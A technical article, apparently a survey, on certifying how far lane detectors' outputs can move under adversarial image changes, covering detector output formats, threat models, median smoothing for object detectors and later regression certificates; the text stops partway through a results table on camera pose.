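# Certified bounds for lane detectors that output curves, row positions or keypoints

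## Lane detectors that output curves or points, and what certifying them means

A lane detector finds the painted lane lines in images from a car's forward-facing camera. Modern detectors are neural networks, used mainly for automated lane centring, a driver-assistance function that steers the car to keep it in the middle of its lane. *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models* (Sato and Chen, 2022) describes the usual arrangement. The detector finds the lines, a lateral controller takes the lane centre as a series of waypoints and computes a steering angle, and an actuator turns the wheel. Errors in the detected lines therefore carry through to the steering.

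An attacker who alters the image can cause such errors on purpose. A certificate is a proof that the resulting error stays within a stated limit. Researchers have developed certificates for image classifiers and for networks that label every pixel, but nobody seems to have published one for lane detectors that return a curve, row positions or keypoints as of October 2026. A bound for lanes has to come from results on related tasks, such as object detection and camera pose estimation, and how well those results transfer depends a good deal on what the detector returns.

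### What comes out of the network

Sato and Chen sort lane detectors into four approaches: segmentation, row-wise classification, curve fitting and anchors. *GFSR* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) also lists keypoints.

| Family | Example | What the network returns |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel mask | SCNN | A grid of probabilities per lane line, one for each pixel of the grid |
| Row-wise choice | UFLD | For each lane line and each preset image row, one score per cell across the row and one more for "no line here" |
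| Line anchor with offsets | CLRNet | 78 numbers per candidate: 2 class scores, start y, start x, angle, length, 72 horizontal coordinates |
| Polynomial | PolyLaneNet | Per line, the 4 coefficients of a cubic, the vertical range over which it applies, and a confidence score |
| Other curve | BézierLaneNet | Per line, 4 control points (8 coordinates) that fix a cubic Bézier curve, with a score for whether the line exists |
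| Keypoints | GANet | A map of likely lane points and, for each point, its offset to the start of its line |

A mask detector such as SCNN only labels pixels, and a separate step extracts curves from the mask. UFLD, a row-anchor detector, avoids most of that work by assuming that a lane line crosses each image row once, so the network only has to choose where. Wang and colleagues point out that a strongly curved or nearly horizontal line can cross a row in several places, but the format can record only one of them.

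CLRNet starts from a straight candidate line, called the anchor, and corrects it row by row. In Wang and colleagues' notation, the $N$ rows are at heights $y_i = \frac{H}{N-1}\,i$ in an image of height $H$. A lane consists of the horizontal positions $x_i$ at those rows, an entry point, an angle and a count of valid points. The 78-number layout in the table comes from the source code of one implementation, OneDL MMDetection's *clr head*. That code uses a canvas 320 pixels high, so its 72 rows are about 4.5 pixels apart.

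PolyLaneNet, a curve-output detector, returns a formula, $x(y) = ay^3 + by^2 + cy + d$, which gives a horizontal position for any height $y$ in the stated range. Wang and colleagues warn that a slight error in such parameters can grow along the curve, so the size of a coefficient error is a poor guide to the size of the position error. Some curve detectors work in three dimensions. For each line, the network in *LaneCPP* (Pittner, 2024) outputs geometry and visibility parameters, the probability that the line exists, and a distribution over line categories.

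In most of these formats, the detector also outputs a score that determines whether a line is kept. Detectors of the CLRNet type produce many candidates, drop those with low confidence, and keep only the top-scoring one among near-duplicates, a step called non-maximum suppression. A small change to the image can change which candidate scores highest and make the reported line jump, even if every candidate has barely moved. The new top candidate may also be a poor line, since Wang and colleagues measured a correlation of only 0.40 between a candidate's confidence and its overlap with the true line, which their recalibrated score raises to 0.69. Bounding every candidate's coordinates is therefore not enough to bound the line that the car follows. Keypoint detectors have a similar weakness when they group points into lines, because missing or mismatched points can spoil a whole line.

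### Which formats are in use

Research in 2026 leans towards anchor detectors. Wang and colleagues build on CLRNet. *Structure-Enhanced Features and Quality-Aware Dynamic Anchor Scoring for Robust Lane Detection* (Cai, Dong and colleagues, 2026) builds on ADNet, which generates new anchors for each image. Work on cheap hardware covers more types of detector. *Real-Time Lane Detection via Efficient Feature Alignment and Covariance Optimization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests one training add-on with three mask detectors (ENet, ERFNet and RESA), two anchor detectors (LaneATT and CLRNet) and BézierLaneNet. Cai and colleagues include UFLD and the polynomial detector LSTR in their comparison as older baselines.

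The older formats are still easier to certify because their output is short and fixed in form, and involves less selection among candidates. Speed also matters, because proofs based on random sampling require running the network hundreds or thousands of times on a single image. Sato and Chen cite more than 300 frames per second for UFLD, against 75 for SAD, a mask detector.

It is harder to establish which type of lane detector production cars use. Sato and Chen cite a reverse-engineering study that found a mask detector in the Tesla Model S. An older release of NVIDIA's *DriveWorks SDK Reference*, the manual for a toolkit for carmakers, lists segmentation, regression and end-to-end models for lane markings, so it doesn't settle which type cars use. The exception is comma.ai's openpilot, open-source driver-assistance software whose code anyone can inspect.

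openpilot used to steer by detected lane lines. In 2021 comma.ai began shipping models that made no reference to them, and from version 0.8.15 the software planned its path from the end-to-end output "instead of lane lines at all times", according to the release notes, *openpilot v0.8.15*. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Level 2 Autonomous Driving on a Single Device*, took the network of that period apart. It returned 6,609 numbers per step, among them lane lines, road edges and the position of the car ahead. The part that mattered for steering was a set of five candidate paths, each consisting of 33 points in three dimensions and one confidence value, and the software followed the path with the highest confidence. Chen and colleagues' own rebuilt version keeps only the paths, which takes 5 × (33 × 3 + 1) = 500 numbers.

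That confidence value expresses uncertainty, but it is not a certificate. The network computes both the path and the confidence from the same image, so an attacker who can change the path may also be able to change the confidence.

The current 0.11 series goes further. comma.ai's release post from early 2026, *openpilot 0.11*, describes two networks. The first predicts lane lines, road edges and the car ahead, and these outputs are "only used for visualization", apart from a fallback that uses the car ahead. The second, a small transformer with two seconds of context, predicts the driving action. *comma.ai openpilot Codebase Analysis*, an outside reading of the code by kvynlim, gives that action as a desired curvature and a desired acceleration, and reports that the second network works from image features extracted by the first. If so, a patch that disturbs the features could disturb both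 the lines and the steering. But a proof about the lines would bound only what is drawn on the screen. A guarantee about openpilot's steering would have to bound the desired curvature. Lane-line certificates matter for systems whose controllers still use the lines.

### What a certificate is

Write $x$ for the camera image, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, and $f_i(x)$ for the $i$-th number in the detector's output, say the position of the left line at row $i$. The threat model is the set $T(x)$ of altered images that the attacker may produce. A certificate is a proof that

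$$l_i \le f_i(x') \le u_i \quad \text{for every } x' \in T(x).$$

For lanes, the interval from $l_i$ to $u_i$ is the certified band at row $i$. Some methods prove bounds that hold with certainty. Others, such as median smoothing, estimate $l_i$ and $u_i$ from random samples, and their bounds hold with a stated confidence such as 99.9%. Median smoothing returns the median of the network's outputs on many noisy copies of the image.

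The definition doesn't limit the band's width, so even a band as wide as the image is a valid certificate, though a useless one. A claim that a detector is certified therefore means little without both the threat model and the band's width.

The most common threat model in the literature allows any change whose overall size stays below a limit, the ℓ2 radius $\varepsilon$:

$$\lVert x' - x \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j (x'_j - x_j)^2} \le \varepsilon.$$

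An 800 by 320 colour image has 768,000 values. An ℓ2 radius of 1 lets an attacker change one colour value of one pixel from zero to full brightness, or change every value in the image by about 0.0011, which is less than a third of the smallest step in an 8-bit image. Turning a 50 by 50 pixel square from black to white is a change of ℓ2 size $\sqrt{7500}$, or about 87.

Stickers and paint need a different threat model, the patch model, in which the attacker may change the pixels inside one bounded region in any way but can't change any outside it. This limits the area of the change instead of its strength. Since the defender doesn't know in advance where the patch will be, a certificate has to cover every position the threat model allows, unless the defender has a good reason to rule some out.

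The road surface is an obvious place for an attacker to put a patch against lane centring, because it is always in the camera's view and already carries dirt, tar and repairs. As the car approaches, the patch's image grows and shifts from frame to frame, and the steering errors it causes change the camera's angle to the patch in later frames. Sato and Chen base their tests on the Dirty Road Patch attack, which was designed to allow for this feedback. A certificate for one image limits the false steering input at one instant but doesn't directly cover the sequence, so someone still has to work out the combined effect over all the frames.

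### Why a mask certificate doesn't carry over

For a mask, the natural certificate is the percentage of pixels whose labels provably cannot change. Lane positions are regressed numbers rather than labels, and almost any change to the input shifts them by some fraction of a pixel. A useful certificate for them therefore bounds how far they can move.

Certifying a percentage of the mask's pixels does not bound the error of a curve fitted to them afterwards, because the uncertified pixels can go anywhere and the percentage doesn't measure how much they affect the fit. Suppose a program fits a straight line by least squares to 20 evenly spaced points, and 19 of them (95%) provably stay where they are. An attacker controls only the last point, the one nearest the car. Moving it sideways by 100 pixels shifts the fitted line by about 19 pixels at that end, and moving it by 400 pixels shifts the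 line by about 74, although the certified share is 95% in both cases.

Row-anchor detectors fall in between, since each row is a small classification problem. The mask method can prove for some rows that the chosen cell stays the same. For the remaining rows it shows only that the choice might change, so a shift to the neighbouring cell, which hardly affects the steering, counts the same as a shift across the road. A useful certificate has to account for the order of the cells and the distance between them.

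### Failed attacks, and lines that are steady but wrong

An attack gives a lower bound on how far the line can move under the threat model, and a certificate gives an upper bound. If an attack shifts the line by 5 pixels and a certificate limits the shift to 40, the worst case is between 5 and 40 pixels. A failed attack doesn't lower the upper bound, because a stronger attack might succeed.

Sato and Chen attacked different kinds of lane detectors. To compare them fairly, they used the same target for all of them, the "expected road center", which is the average of the detected lines weighted by their probabilities. They then optimised patches to push that average left or right. In the examples they show, the patches badly disrupt SCNN's lines, while PolyLaneNet's stay roughly on the real ones. This is decent evidence that PolyLaneNet is harder to attack this way, but how far a different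 patch could move its lines remains unknown.

A steady output can also be wrong. A detector that ignores the camera and always reports a straight lane dead ahead would have a certified band of zero width under every threat model, but a car following it would leave the road at the first bend. Sato and Chen mention earlier work that found curve-fitting detectors biased towards straight lines, because most lanes in the training data are straight. That bias would improve a detector's certificate.

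The two properties combine into a single error bound when the true position is known. If the detector's output on the clean image is off by $e$ pixels, and tampering can move that output by at most $B$ pixels, the total error is at most $e + B$. We know $e$ on a test set, where people have marked the lines by hand, but not on the road.

A car on the road has only the image its camera delivered, which may already contain a patch. The usual threat models are symmetric, so if the tampered image lies within $\varepsilon$ of the clean one, the clean one lies within $\varepsilon$ of the tampered one. The same holds for two images that differ only inside an allowed patch region. A band the car computes from the image it received therefore contains the position the same detector would have reported without the attack.

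### The 20-pixel rule

To judge whether a band is narrow enough one needs a yardstick, and the usual one comes from a 2017 competition, the TuSimple Lane Detection Challenge. Its accuracy score compares the detected line with the true line at a set $H$ of image rows. A row counts as correct if the two are within 20 pixels of each other, and the accuracy is the share of correct rows:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{|H|} \sum_{i \in H} tp_i, \qquad tp_i = 1 \text{ if } |x_i - x_i^{\text{true}}| \le 20, \text{ otherwise } 0.$$

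A whole line counts as found if its accuracy exceeds 0.85. TuSimple, whose highway scenes are fairly simple, has lost some standing as a benchmark (Cai and colleagues use it only as an auxiliary test), but its scoring rule is convenient for certification. Counting only the rows where the entire certified band lies within 20 pixels of the true line gives a lower bound on the detector's accuracy under any attack within the threat model.

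The 20-pixel threshold is not a safety limit. Sato and Chen found no justification for either threshold. They argue that a car can hold the lane centre with errors above 20 pixels if the detected lines run parallel to the real ones, and that errors close to the car matter more than errors far away. The distance on the road that 20 pixels represents also grows with distance from the car. For an illustrative camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, it is 0.2 metres sideways at 10 metres ahead and 1 metre at 50 metres.

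The accuracy score can rank detectors wrongly. In Sato and Chen's attacked examples, SCNN's lines were wrecked and PolyLaneNet's were usable, yet SCNN always got the higher accuracy. Using metrics based on how far a simulated car drifts from the lane centre, they concluded that some of the field's gains in accuracy may have made driving worse. Accuracy can also understate the gap between detectors. In Cai and colleagues' results on another dataset, VIL-100, UFLD reaches an accuracy of 85.2% and their own enhanced ADNet 94.4%, but on an F1 score that requires the detected and true lines to overlap, the two detectors score 31.0 and 91.3.

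## How median smoothing bounds the output of an object detector

An object detector returns coordinates, as most lane detectors do. For each object it finds, it gives the corners of a bounding box (a rectangle around the object), a class label such as "car" or "dog", and an objectness score, which estimates how likely the box is to contain an object. In *Detection as Regression*, Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020) published what they believed to be the first certificate for such detectors. They treated the whole detector as a function from an image to a list of numbers and bounded each number separately. The mathematics doesn't require the numbers to be box corners, so it is a natural starting point for lane detectors.

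Median smoothing is a form of randomized smoothing. It runs the network on many copies of the image, each with fresh Gaussian noise added to every pixel value, and combines the outputs. Altering the image shifts every noisy copy by the same amount. If the shift is small compared with the noise, the old and new distributions of copies largely overlap, so statistics computed over the outputs can't change much, even if the network is erratic on single images. The choice of statistic determines how good the bound is.

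### Why the average gives a weak bound

The obvious choice is the average. Write $f$ for one output number of the base model, $G$ for the noise and $\sigma$ for the noise's standard deviation. Mean smoothing returns

$$g(x) = \mathbb{E}[f(x+G)], \qquad G \sim N(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Suppose $f$ always lies between a lower limit $l$ and an upper limit $u$. Chiang and colleagues show that if an attacker adds a change $\delta$ to the image, then

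$$l + (u-l)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\eta(x) - \lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right) \;\le\; g(x+\delta) \;\le\; l + (u-l)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\eta(x) + \lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\eta(x) = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{g(x)-l}{u-l}\right)$ and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. In words: rescale the average to lie between 0 and 1, find the point on the bell curve with that share of the area to its left, move the point by $\lVert\delta\rVert_2/\sigma$ in either direction, and convert back.

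This works well for a classifier, whose outputs are probabilities between 0 and 1, but not for a coordinate. For example, if a horizontal coordinate in an image 800 pixels wide has an average of 400, the noise level and attack size from the paper's experiments, $\sigma = 0.25$ and $\varepsilon = 0.36$, give a bound that runs from pixel 60 to pixel 740. Even an attack of size 0.025, a tenth of the noise level, gives a bound of 32 pixels either way, more than TuSimple's 20-pixel tolerance.

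The formula uses only the average and the two limits, so the bound is the same whether the detector returned 400 for every noisy copy or 0 for half of them and 800 for the rest. The bound also depends on the object's position. When the average is 40, near the edge of the image, the same attack gives a range of about 1 to 335, half as wide as for an object in the middle. Chiang and colleagues warn that this encourages attacks on values roughly midway between the two limits.

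If the output has no limits, as with the coefficients of a polynomial, the bound on the average is infinite. A better proof would not fix this, because a few extreme values can move an average any distance. If the detector returns a million on one noisy copy in a thousand, that copy alone adds a thousand to the average, and an attacker who makes such copies slightly more common can move the result a long way. The average can also be an answer the detector never gave. If the detector draws a box around one car in half the copies and around another car in the other half, the mean box sits between the two cars.

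### Percentiles instead of the mean

Median smoothing replaces the average with the middle value, which a few wild outputs hardly affect. The proof needs other percentiles too, so the definition covers them all. For a share $p$ between 0 and 1, the smoothed percentile $h_p(x)$ is the value that a share $p$ of the noisy outputs falls at or below. There are two versions, which differ only when the outputs take separate values with gaps between them:

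$$\underline{h}_p(x) = \sup\{y : \mathbb{P}[f(x+G) \le y] \le p\}, \qquad \overline{h}_p(x) = \inf\{y : \mathbb{P}[f(x+G) \le y] \ge p\}.$$

The median is $h_{0.5}$. The central lemma of Chiang and colleagues is that for every change $\delta$ of ℓ2 size below $\varepsilon$,

$$\underline{h}_{\underline{p}}(x) \;\le\; h_p(x+\delta) \;\le\; \overline{h}_{\overline{p}}(x), \qquad \underline{p} = \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \tfrac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right), \quad \overline{p} = \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right).$$

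A percentile of the outputs on the altered image lies between two other percentiles of the outputs on the original image. Both limits come from the original image alone, so finding them doesn't require searching through possible attacks.

The proof uses a result from *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019). If $F$ is any function with values between 0 and 1, and $\hat F$ is its average under the noise, then $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\hat F(x))$ is 1-Lipschitz, which means that it never changes by more than the distance the input moves. Among all functions $F$ with the same average at $x$, the one that makes $\hat F$ climb fastest in a given direction equals 1 on the far side of a plane perpendicular to that direction and 0 on the near side. For that function, $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\hat F)$ is a straight line with slope 1 along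 that direction, so it can't be steeper for any other $F$.

The upper half of the lemma now takes four steps.

1. Compute the upper percentile on the original image, $t = \overline{h}_{\overline{p}}(x)$, and treat it as a fixed number from here on.
2. Let $F(z)$ be 1 if $f(z) \le t$ and 0 otherwise. Its smoothed version $\hat F(x)$ is the share of noisy outputs at or below $t$, which is at least $\overline{p}$ because of how we chose $t$.
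3. Apply the Lipschitz property. Moving the image by $\delta$ lowers $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\hat F)$ by at most $\varepsilon$, so $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\hat F(x+\delta)) \ge \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\overline{p}) - \varepsilon = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$.
4. Hence $\hat F(x+\delta) \ge p$. On the altered image a share of at least $p$ of the outputs still lies at or below $t$, so the $p$-th percentile there is at most $t$.

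The proof of the lower bound is the same with the directions reversed. Step 2 is useful because checking only whether the output exceeds $t$ turns a number of any size into a 0 or a 1, which mean smoothing handles well.

For the median, $\Phi^{-1}(0.5) = 0$, so the two percentiles are $\Phi(-\varepsilon/\sigma)$ and $\Phi(\varepsilon/\sigma)$. In the paper's setting, $\varepsilon/\sigma = 0.36/0.25 = 1.44$, which gives roughly the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles. If the outputs in the 800-pixel example are normally distributed around 400 with a standard deviation of 4 pixels, the median is guaranteed to stay within 5.8 pixels of 400, while the mean is only guaranteed to stay within 340 pixels.

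If fewer than 7.5% of the noisy copies give extreme values on one side, the bound on that side doesn't depend on how extreme they are. Once the share passes 7.5%, the bound jumps out to those values.

The lemma's bound can't be tightened without knowing more about the network. If $f$ is a weighted sum of the pixel values, an attacker can move the median exactly to the bound by changing each pixel in proportion to its weight.

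### Estimating the percentiles from samples

Nobody can compute these percentiles exactly for a neural network, so Chiang and colleagues estimate them from $n = 2{,}000$ noisy copies. They sort the outputs from smallest to largest, $K_1 \le K_2 \le \dots \le K_n$. The 1,850th value may by chance fall below the true 92.5th percentile, so they use a value further up the list, $K_q$, with $q$ chosen so that $K_q$ is at least the true percentile with 99.999% confidence.

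Finding $q$ takes only the binomial distribution. Each output falls below the true percentile with probability $\overline{p}$ (assuming no ties), and $K_q$ is high enough if at most $q-1$ outputs do so:

$$\mathbb{P}\!\left[K_q \ge \overline{h}_{\overline{p}}(x)\right] = \sum_{i=0}^{q-1} \binom{n}{i}\, \overline{p}^{\,i}\,(1-\overline{p})^{n-i}.$$

The paper prints this sum with $i$ running from 1 to $q$, which is one place too far. This error hardly matters for most positions, but at the end of the list it would let the largest of the 2,000 outputs pass as an upper bound for practically any attack size.

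With $\overline{p} = 0.925$, the correct sum gives a $q$ of roughly 1,900, and the matching lower position is roughly 100. Sampling therefore widens the bound from the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles to about the 5th and 95th percentiles of the observed outputs. The confidence applies to each bound separately. A box has four coordinates and a label, each with a lower and an upper bound, which makes ten bounds. If each fails with probability at most 1 in 100,000, the probability that at least one fails is at most 1 in 10,000.

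The sampling also puts a ceiling on the attack size. The highest value available is $K_n$, the largest output seen. It falls short of the true percentile only if all $n$ outputs do, which has probability $\overline{p}^{\,n}$. Confidence of 99.999% therefore requires

$$1 - \overline{p}^{\,n} \ge 0.99999 \;\Longleftrightarrow\; \overline{p} \le \left(10^{-5}\right)^{1/2000} \approx 0.99426.$$

Since $\overline{p} = \Phi(\varepsilon/\sigma)$, a finite upper bound requires $\varepsilon/\sigma \le \Phi^{-1}(0.99426) \approx 2.53$. With $\sigma = 0.25$, the largest radius with a finite bound is about 0.63. At any larger radius, the only valid upper bound is infinity, even if all 2,000 outputs are identical.

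More samples raise the ceiling very slowly. With 100,000 samples, fifty times as many, it reaches about 0.92. Doubling the noise doubles the ceiling, but the network must then process much noisier images. Even with both changes, the ceiling stays far below the ℓ2 size of a sticker on the road, which can be around 87 even for a small sticker.

The lemma bounds the true median, but a running system can only estimate it, using the 1,000th of the 2,000 sorted outputs. With that many samples, the estimate has a standard error of about one percentile point, so the difference is usually small. But one percentile point can be several pixels where the outputs near the median are spread out.

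### Turning a list of boxes into a fixed set of numbers

The lemma applies to one number at a time, and that number has to describe the same thing in every noisy copy. But the number and order of a detector's boxes can change from copy to copy, so "the left edge of box 2" may refer to a car in one copy and a dog in another.

To fix this, Chiang and colleagues sort the boxes by objectness score or by the position of the box's centre. They also divide the boxes into bins by class label, by location on a 3 by 3 grid, or by both. Finally, they pad each bin's list to a common length with the value infinity.

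If boxes are only sorted, missed detections can loosen the bounds. Suppose an image contains three cars in a row and the detector misses the leftmost in some noisy copies. In those copies the second car takes first place and the third takes second. If this happens in more than 7.5% of the copies, the bound for first place stretches from one car to the next, even though the detector located each car perfectly whenever it found it. Binning boxes by grid cell and object class limits this effect, because a missed detection in one bin doesn't renumber the boxes in another. However, a box whose centre is close to a grid line can still switch bins under the noise.

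The infinities also let the coordinate bounds certify that an object exists. If a place is empty in too many copies, its upper bound is infinite, and the certificate can't rule out an attack that makes the object disappear. The method treats the label as a fifth coordinate and certifies it only if its lower and upper bounds are equal.

Median smoothing works on the detector's final output, after non-maximum suppression. For lanes, this is the method's most attractive property, because the bound also covers the choice between candidate lines, which the detector makes again for each noisy copy. But each coordinate gets its own median, so the reported box can take its left edge from one noisy copy and its right edge from another.

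The program scores a predicted box by its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Each of the four coordinates has a lower and an upper bound, which makes 16 extreme boxes. If the worst of these has an IoU above 0.5 with the true box, the detection is certifiably correct. If the bounds allow the box to shrink to nothing, the worst-case IoU is zero.

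### Why a denoiser goes in front

Noise with $\sigma = 0.25$, a quarter of the full brightness range, makes an image very grainy, and an off-the-shelf detector wasn't trained on such images. Classifiers have the same problem. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) explains that smoothed classifiers tend to perform poorly because the base classifier isn't robust to Gaussian noise, and that one remedy is to train it on noisy images.

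Retraining a detector takes a lot of compute, so Chiang and colleagues instead adopted a method from *Denoised Smoothing* (2020), which placed a separately trained denoising network in front of an unchanged classifier. The certificate still holds because the lemma applies to any function $f$, including one that denoises an image and then runs the detector. The program has to add the noise before denoising each copy, so the denoiser runs as many times as the detector. Better denoising makes the detector's outputs agree more closely, which narrows the gap between the percentiles.

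### Results on object detection

The main experiments used YOLOv3, a widely used detector, on 5,000 images from MS-COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs with labelled objects. The measure is average precision (AP), which combines precision (the share of reported boxes that are right) with recall (the share of real objects found) over a range of objectness thresholds. Certified AP is a lower limit on the AP under any attack of size up to 0.36.

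| Detector | AP before smoothing | AP after smoothing | Certified AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 48.66% | 31.93% | 4.21% |
| Mask R-CNN | 51.28% | 30.53% | 1.67% |
| Faster R-CNN | 50.47% | 29.89% | 1.54% |

Smoothing reduces YOLOv3's accuracy by about a third even without an attack. Part of that drop may come from how accuracy was measured. The smoothed detector's AP is the area under a precision-recall curve that has only five thresholds and stops at 38% recall. If the plain detector's AP comes from a full curve, the comparison favors the plain detector.

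Mask R-CNN and Faster R-CNN are more accurate than YOLOv3 on clean images, but their certified AP is less than half of YOLOv3's. Chiang and colleagues found this surprising and didn't explain it. The result fits the lemma, which gives tighter bounds when a detector's answers agree across noisy copies, regardless of how good its answer is on the clean image. When choosing a lane detector to certify, it therefore makes sense to test its consistency under noise first.

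The preparation steps strongly affect both AP and certified AP. With no bins and boxes sorted by objectness, YOLOv3 reached an AP of 17.60% and a certified AP of 1.24%. With both kinds of bins and boxes sorted by location, AP rose to 32.04% and certified AP to 4.18% (a second run of the same setup gave the slightly different numbers in the table). Removing the denoiser from this best setup cut AP to 9.49% and certified AP to 0.44%.

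The certified AP of 4%, which Chiang and colleagues call far below what real applications need, reflects a loss of recall and a much larger loss of precision. At an objectness threshold of 0.8, the smoothed detector found 20.87% of all objects and provably kept 11.44% under attack, so more than half of its correct boxes were certified. Precision fell from 91.93% to 29.73% because the calculation has to assume the largest number of boxes that any permitted attack might produce, and nearly all of these are false detections. A lane detector with a fixed number of lines can produce far fewer false detections, so the share of correct boxes that stay certified is probably a better guide to what to expect from it.

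In a further test on the first 500 images, that share varied with the attack size. The last column gives the certified recall divided by the clean recall of 16.07%.

| Attack size $\varepsilon$ | Certified precision | Certified recall | Share of correct boxes certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 63.13% | 13.46% | 84% |
| 0.25 | 41.39% | 10.79% | 67% |
| 0.36 | 28.86% | 9.10% | 57% |
| 0.50 | 15.82% | 6.78% | 42% |

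These boxes only had to keep an IoU of at least 0.5 to be certified. A box 100 pixels wide can shift sideways by 33 pixels and still meet that threshold, so a certified box may have moved further than the 20 pixels that TuSimple allows a lane line.

The sample of 500 images remains from the submitted version of the paper, which used it throughout. In the NeurIPS reviews of *Detection as Regression* (2020), one reviewer objected that the differences between the sorting methods were smaller than the statistical noise in so small a sample. The main results in the final version cover all 5,000 images.

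### How loose is the bound?

Chiang and colleagues attacked their best smoothed detector with Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), an established attack on object detectors, to see how close an actual attack comes to the certified worst case. Recall fell by only 1.1%, while the certificate allowed for the loss of nearly half the correct boxes, so they concluded that the bound is probably quite loose.

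The bounds are probably loose, for two reasons. First, the lemma has to cover every function that fits the observed outputs. The worst of these responds to the attack as directly as a weighted sum of pixels would, and a trained detector is unlikely to behave like that. Second, the IoU check lets all four edges of a box take their worst values together, although there may be no single change to the image that achieves this. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) tries to reduce similar looseness for classifiers, with a certified radius that accounts for how steeply the network responds near the given image.

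Still, the attack was not strong. It took 20 steps and estimated each step's direction from 5 noisy copies. When Salman and colleagues attacked smoothed classifiers, their attack kept getting stronger up to about 128 copies, and with a single copy it did worse than an ordinary attack that ignored the smoothing. *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) later ran DAG for 100 steps to make sure that the attack reached its maximum permitted size on every model tested.

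DAG also targets the detector's classification stage, trying to make the network mislabel objects rather than to shift the edges of a box sideways. For lanes, the danger is a sideways shift, so the 1.1% is weak evidence about coordinates. One of the NeurIPS reviewers had asked for an attack designed for this particular defence. Averaging over noisy copies partly meets that request, but an attack on the median coordinates themselves would be more informative.

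### The cost of 2,000 passes

Each smoothed detection took 2,000 runs of the network, compared with one for a plain detection. Even at 300 images per second, a lane detector would need almost seven seconds to process 2,000 noisy copies of a single camera frame. Certifying a classifier typically takes even more samples, tens or hundreds of thousands according to *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025).

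The number of samples hasn't come down much in later uses of the method. In *Stochastic BIQA*, Shumitskaya, Pautov and colleagues (2024) applied median smoothing to networks that rate the visual quality of images. Each network returns a single score, so no sorting or binning is necessary, but the researchers again took 2,000 samples. They saved time by using a small seven-layer denoiser, which worked almost as well as DnCNN, the type that Chiang and colleagues had used, and denoisers based on diffusion models. Those alternatives were all 10 to 100 times slower.

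In 2026 Lébé and colleagues still say the 2,000 passes are the obstacle to using median smoothing where speed is critical. One alternative they list, formal verification, proves bounds without sampling but has so far covered only small cases, such as a runway detector on image crops of 128 by 128 pixels. Their own detector needs just one pass, and its design limits how much a change in the image can alter its layers' outputs. But they left the part that computes the box coordinates unconstrained, because it is not yet known how well networks with this limit can do regression. They claim no certificate for the detector.

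The ceiling formula gives the minimum number of samples. For $\varepsilon = 0.36$ and $\sigma = 0.25$, a finite bound at 99.999% confidence requires $0.925^{\,n} \le 10^{-5}$, which takes 148 samples, or about half a second at 300 images per second. With so few samples, the bounds are the smallest and largest outputs seen, so a single stray output is enough to ruin them.

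## Later certificates for camera pose and trajectory prediction

Median smoothing starts from an attack size and computes how far the output can move. With most of the regression certificates that followed, the user instead chooses how much movement is acceptable, and the method computes the largest attack size for which the output provably stays within that tolerance. For a lane line, the tolerance could be TuSimple's 20 pixels, and the result would be an ℓ2 radius.

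Researchers tested these certificates on camera pose estimation and trajectory prediction, which resemble lane detection. Camera pose estimation turns an image into a few coordinates, and a predicted trajectory is an ordered set of points, like a lane line.

### Acceptance regions and trimmed averages

Miri Rekavandi, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2024), in *RS-Reg*, let the user choose an acceptance region, the range of outputs that count as good enough. For a camera in a scene 100 metres across, it might be everything within half a metre of the expected position. Let $p_A$ be the probability that the base model's output on a noisy copy falls in this region. The user also chooses $P$, the lowest probability to tolerate under attack. For every attack of ℓ2 size up to

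$$R = \sigma\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(P)\right),$$

a noisy run of the base model still lands in the region with probability at least $P$. With $\sigma = 0.25$, $p_A = 0.99$ and $P = 0.8$, for example, $R$ is about 0.37. If the output has several coordinates, the smallest of their radii counts.

The 99.999% in median smoothing is the chance that the sampling gave a valid bound. $P$ is the minimum probability that the output stays in the region on each run, so some outputs can fall outside it even if the sampling was perfect. A detector that processes 20 frames a second with $P = 0.8$ could return an unacceptable line four times a second under attack.

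Combining several runs should help. RS-Reg averages them, which, as in mean smoothing, works only for bounded outputs. With finitely many samples, it also needs a "discount", a wider acceptance region for the average than for the base model.

Miri Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized α-Smoothing for Regression Models*, removed both requirements by trimming. Their method sorts the $n$ noisy outputs, drops a share $\alpha$ from each end and averages the rest. With $\alpha = 0$ this is the ordinary mean, and as $\alpha$ approaches one half it becomes the median. When the acceptance region is an interval, the unacceptable outputs sit at the ends of the sorted list. If there are at most $\alpha n$ of them, trimming removes them all, and the average of what remains must lie in the region. So if each output is acceptable with probability $q$,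 the trimmed average is acceptable with probability at least

$$\mathbb{P}\left[\text{Binomial}(n, 1-q) \le \alpha n\right].$$

Suppose 90% of the base model's outputs are acceptable and $n = 50$. Without trimming, the guarantee requires all 50 to be acceptable, and the probability of that is about 0.5%. Trimming with $\alpha = 0.2$ raises the probability of meeting the guarantee's requirement to 99%. The trimming has to exceed the share of bad outputs by some margin, and Miri Rekavandi and colleagues put the minimum trimming for this example at 13.6%.

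The certified radius has the same form as before, except that $P$ is replaced by the smaller value of $q$ that is enough to reach $P$ after trimming, so the same base model gets a larger radius. The paper presents this as the first probabilistic certificate for all regression models with continuous outputs, but median smoothing already covered unbounded outputs in 2020.

### Camera pose on the Cambridge Landmarks

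The main experiment used DSAC\*, a network-based system that estimates a camera's position from a single photograph, on three scenes from the Cambridge Landmarks dataset. The last column was calculated from the paper's settings, and the paper does not report these values.

| Scene | Images | Noise $\sigma$ | Accepted error per coordinate | $P$ | Largest radius the settings allow |
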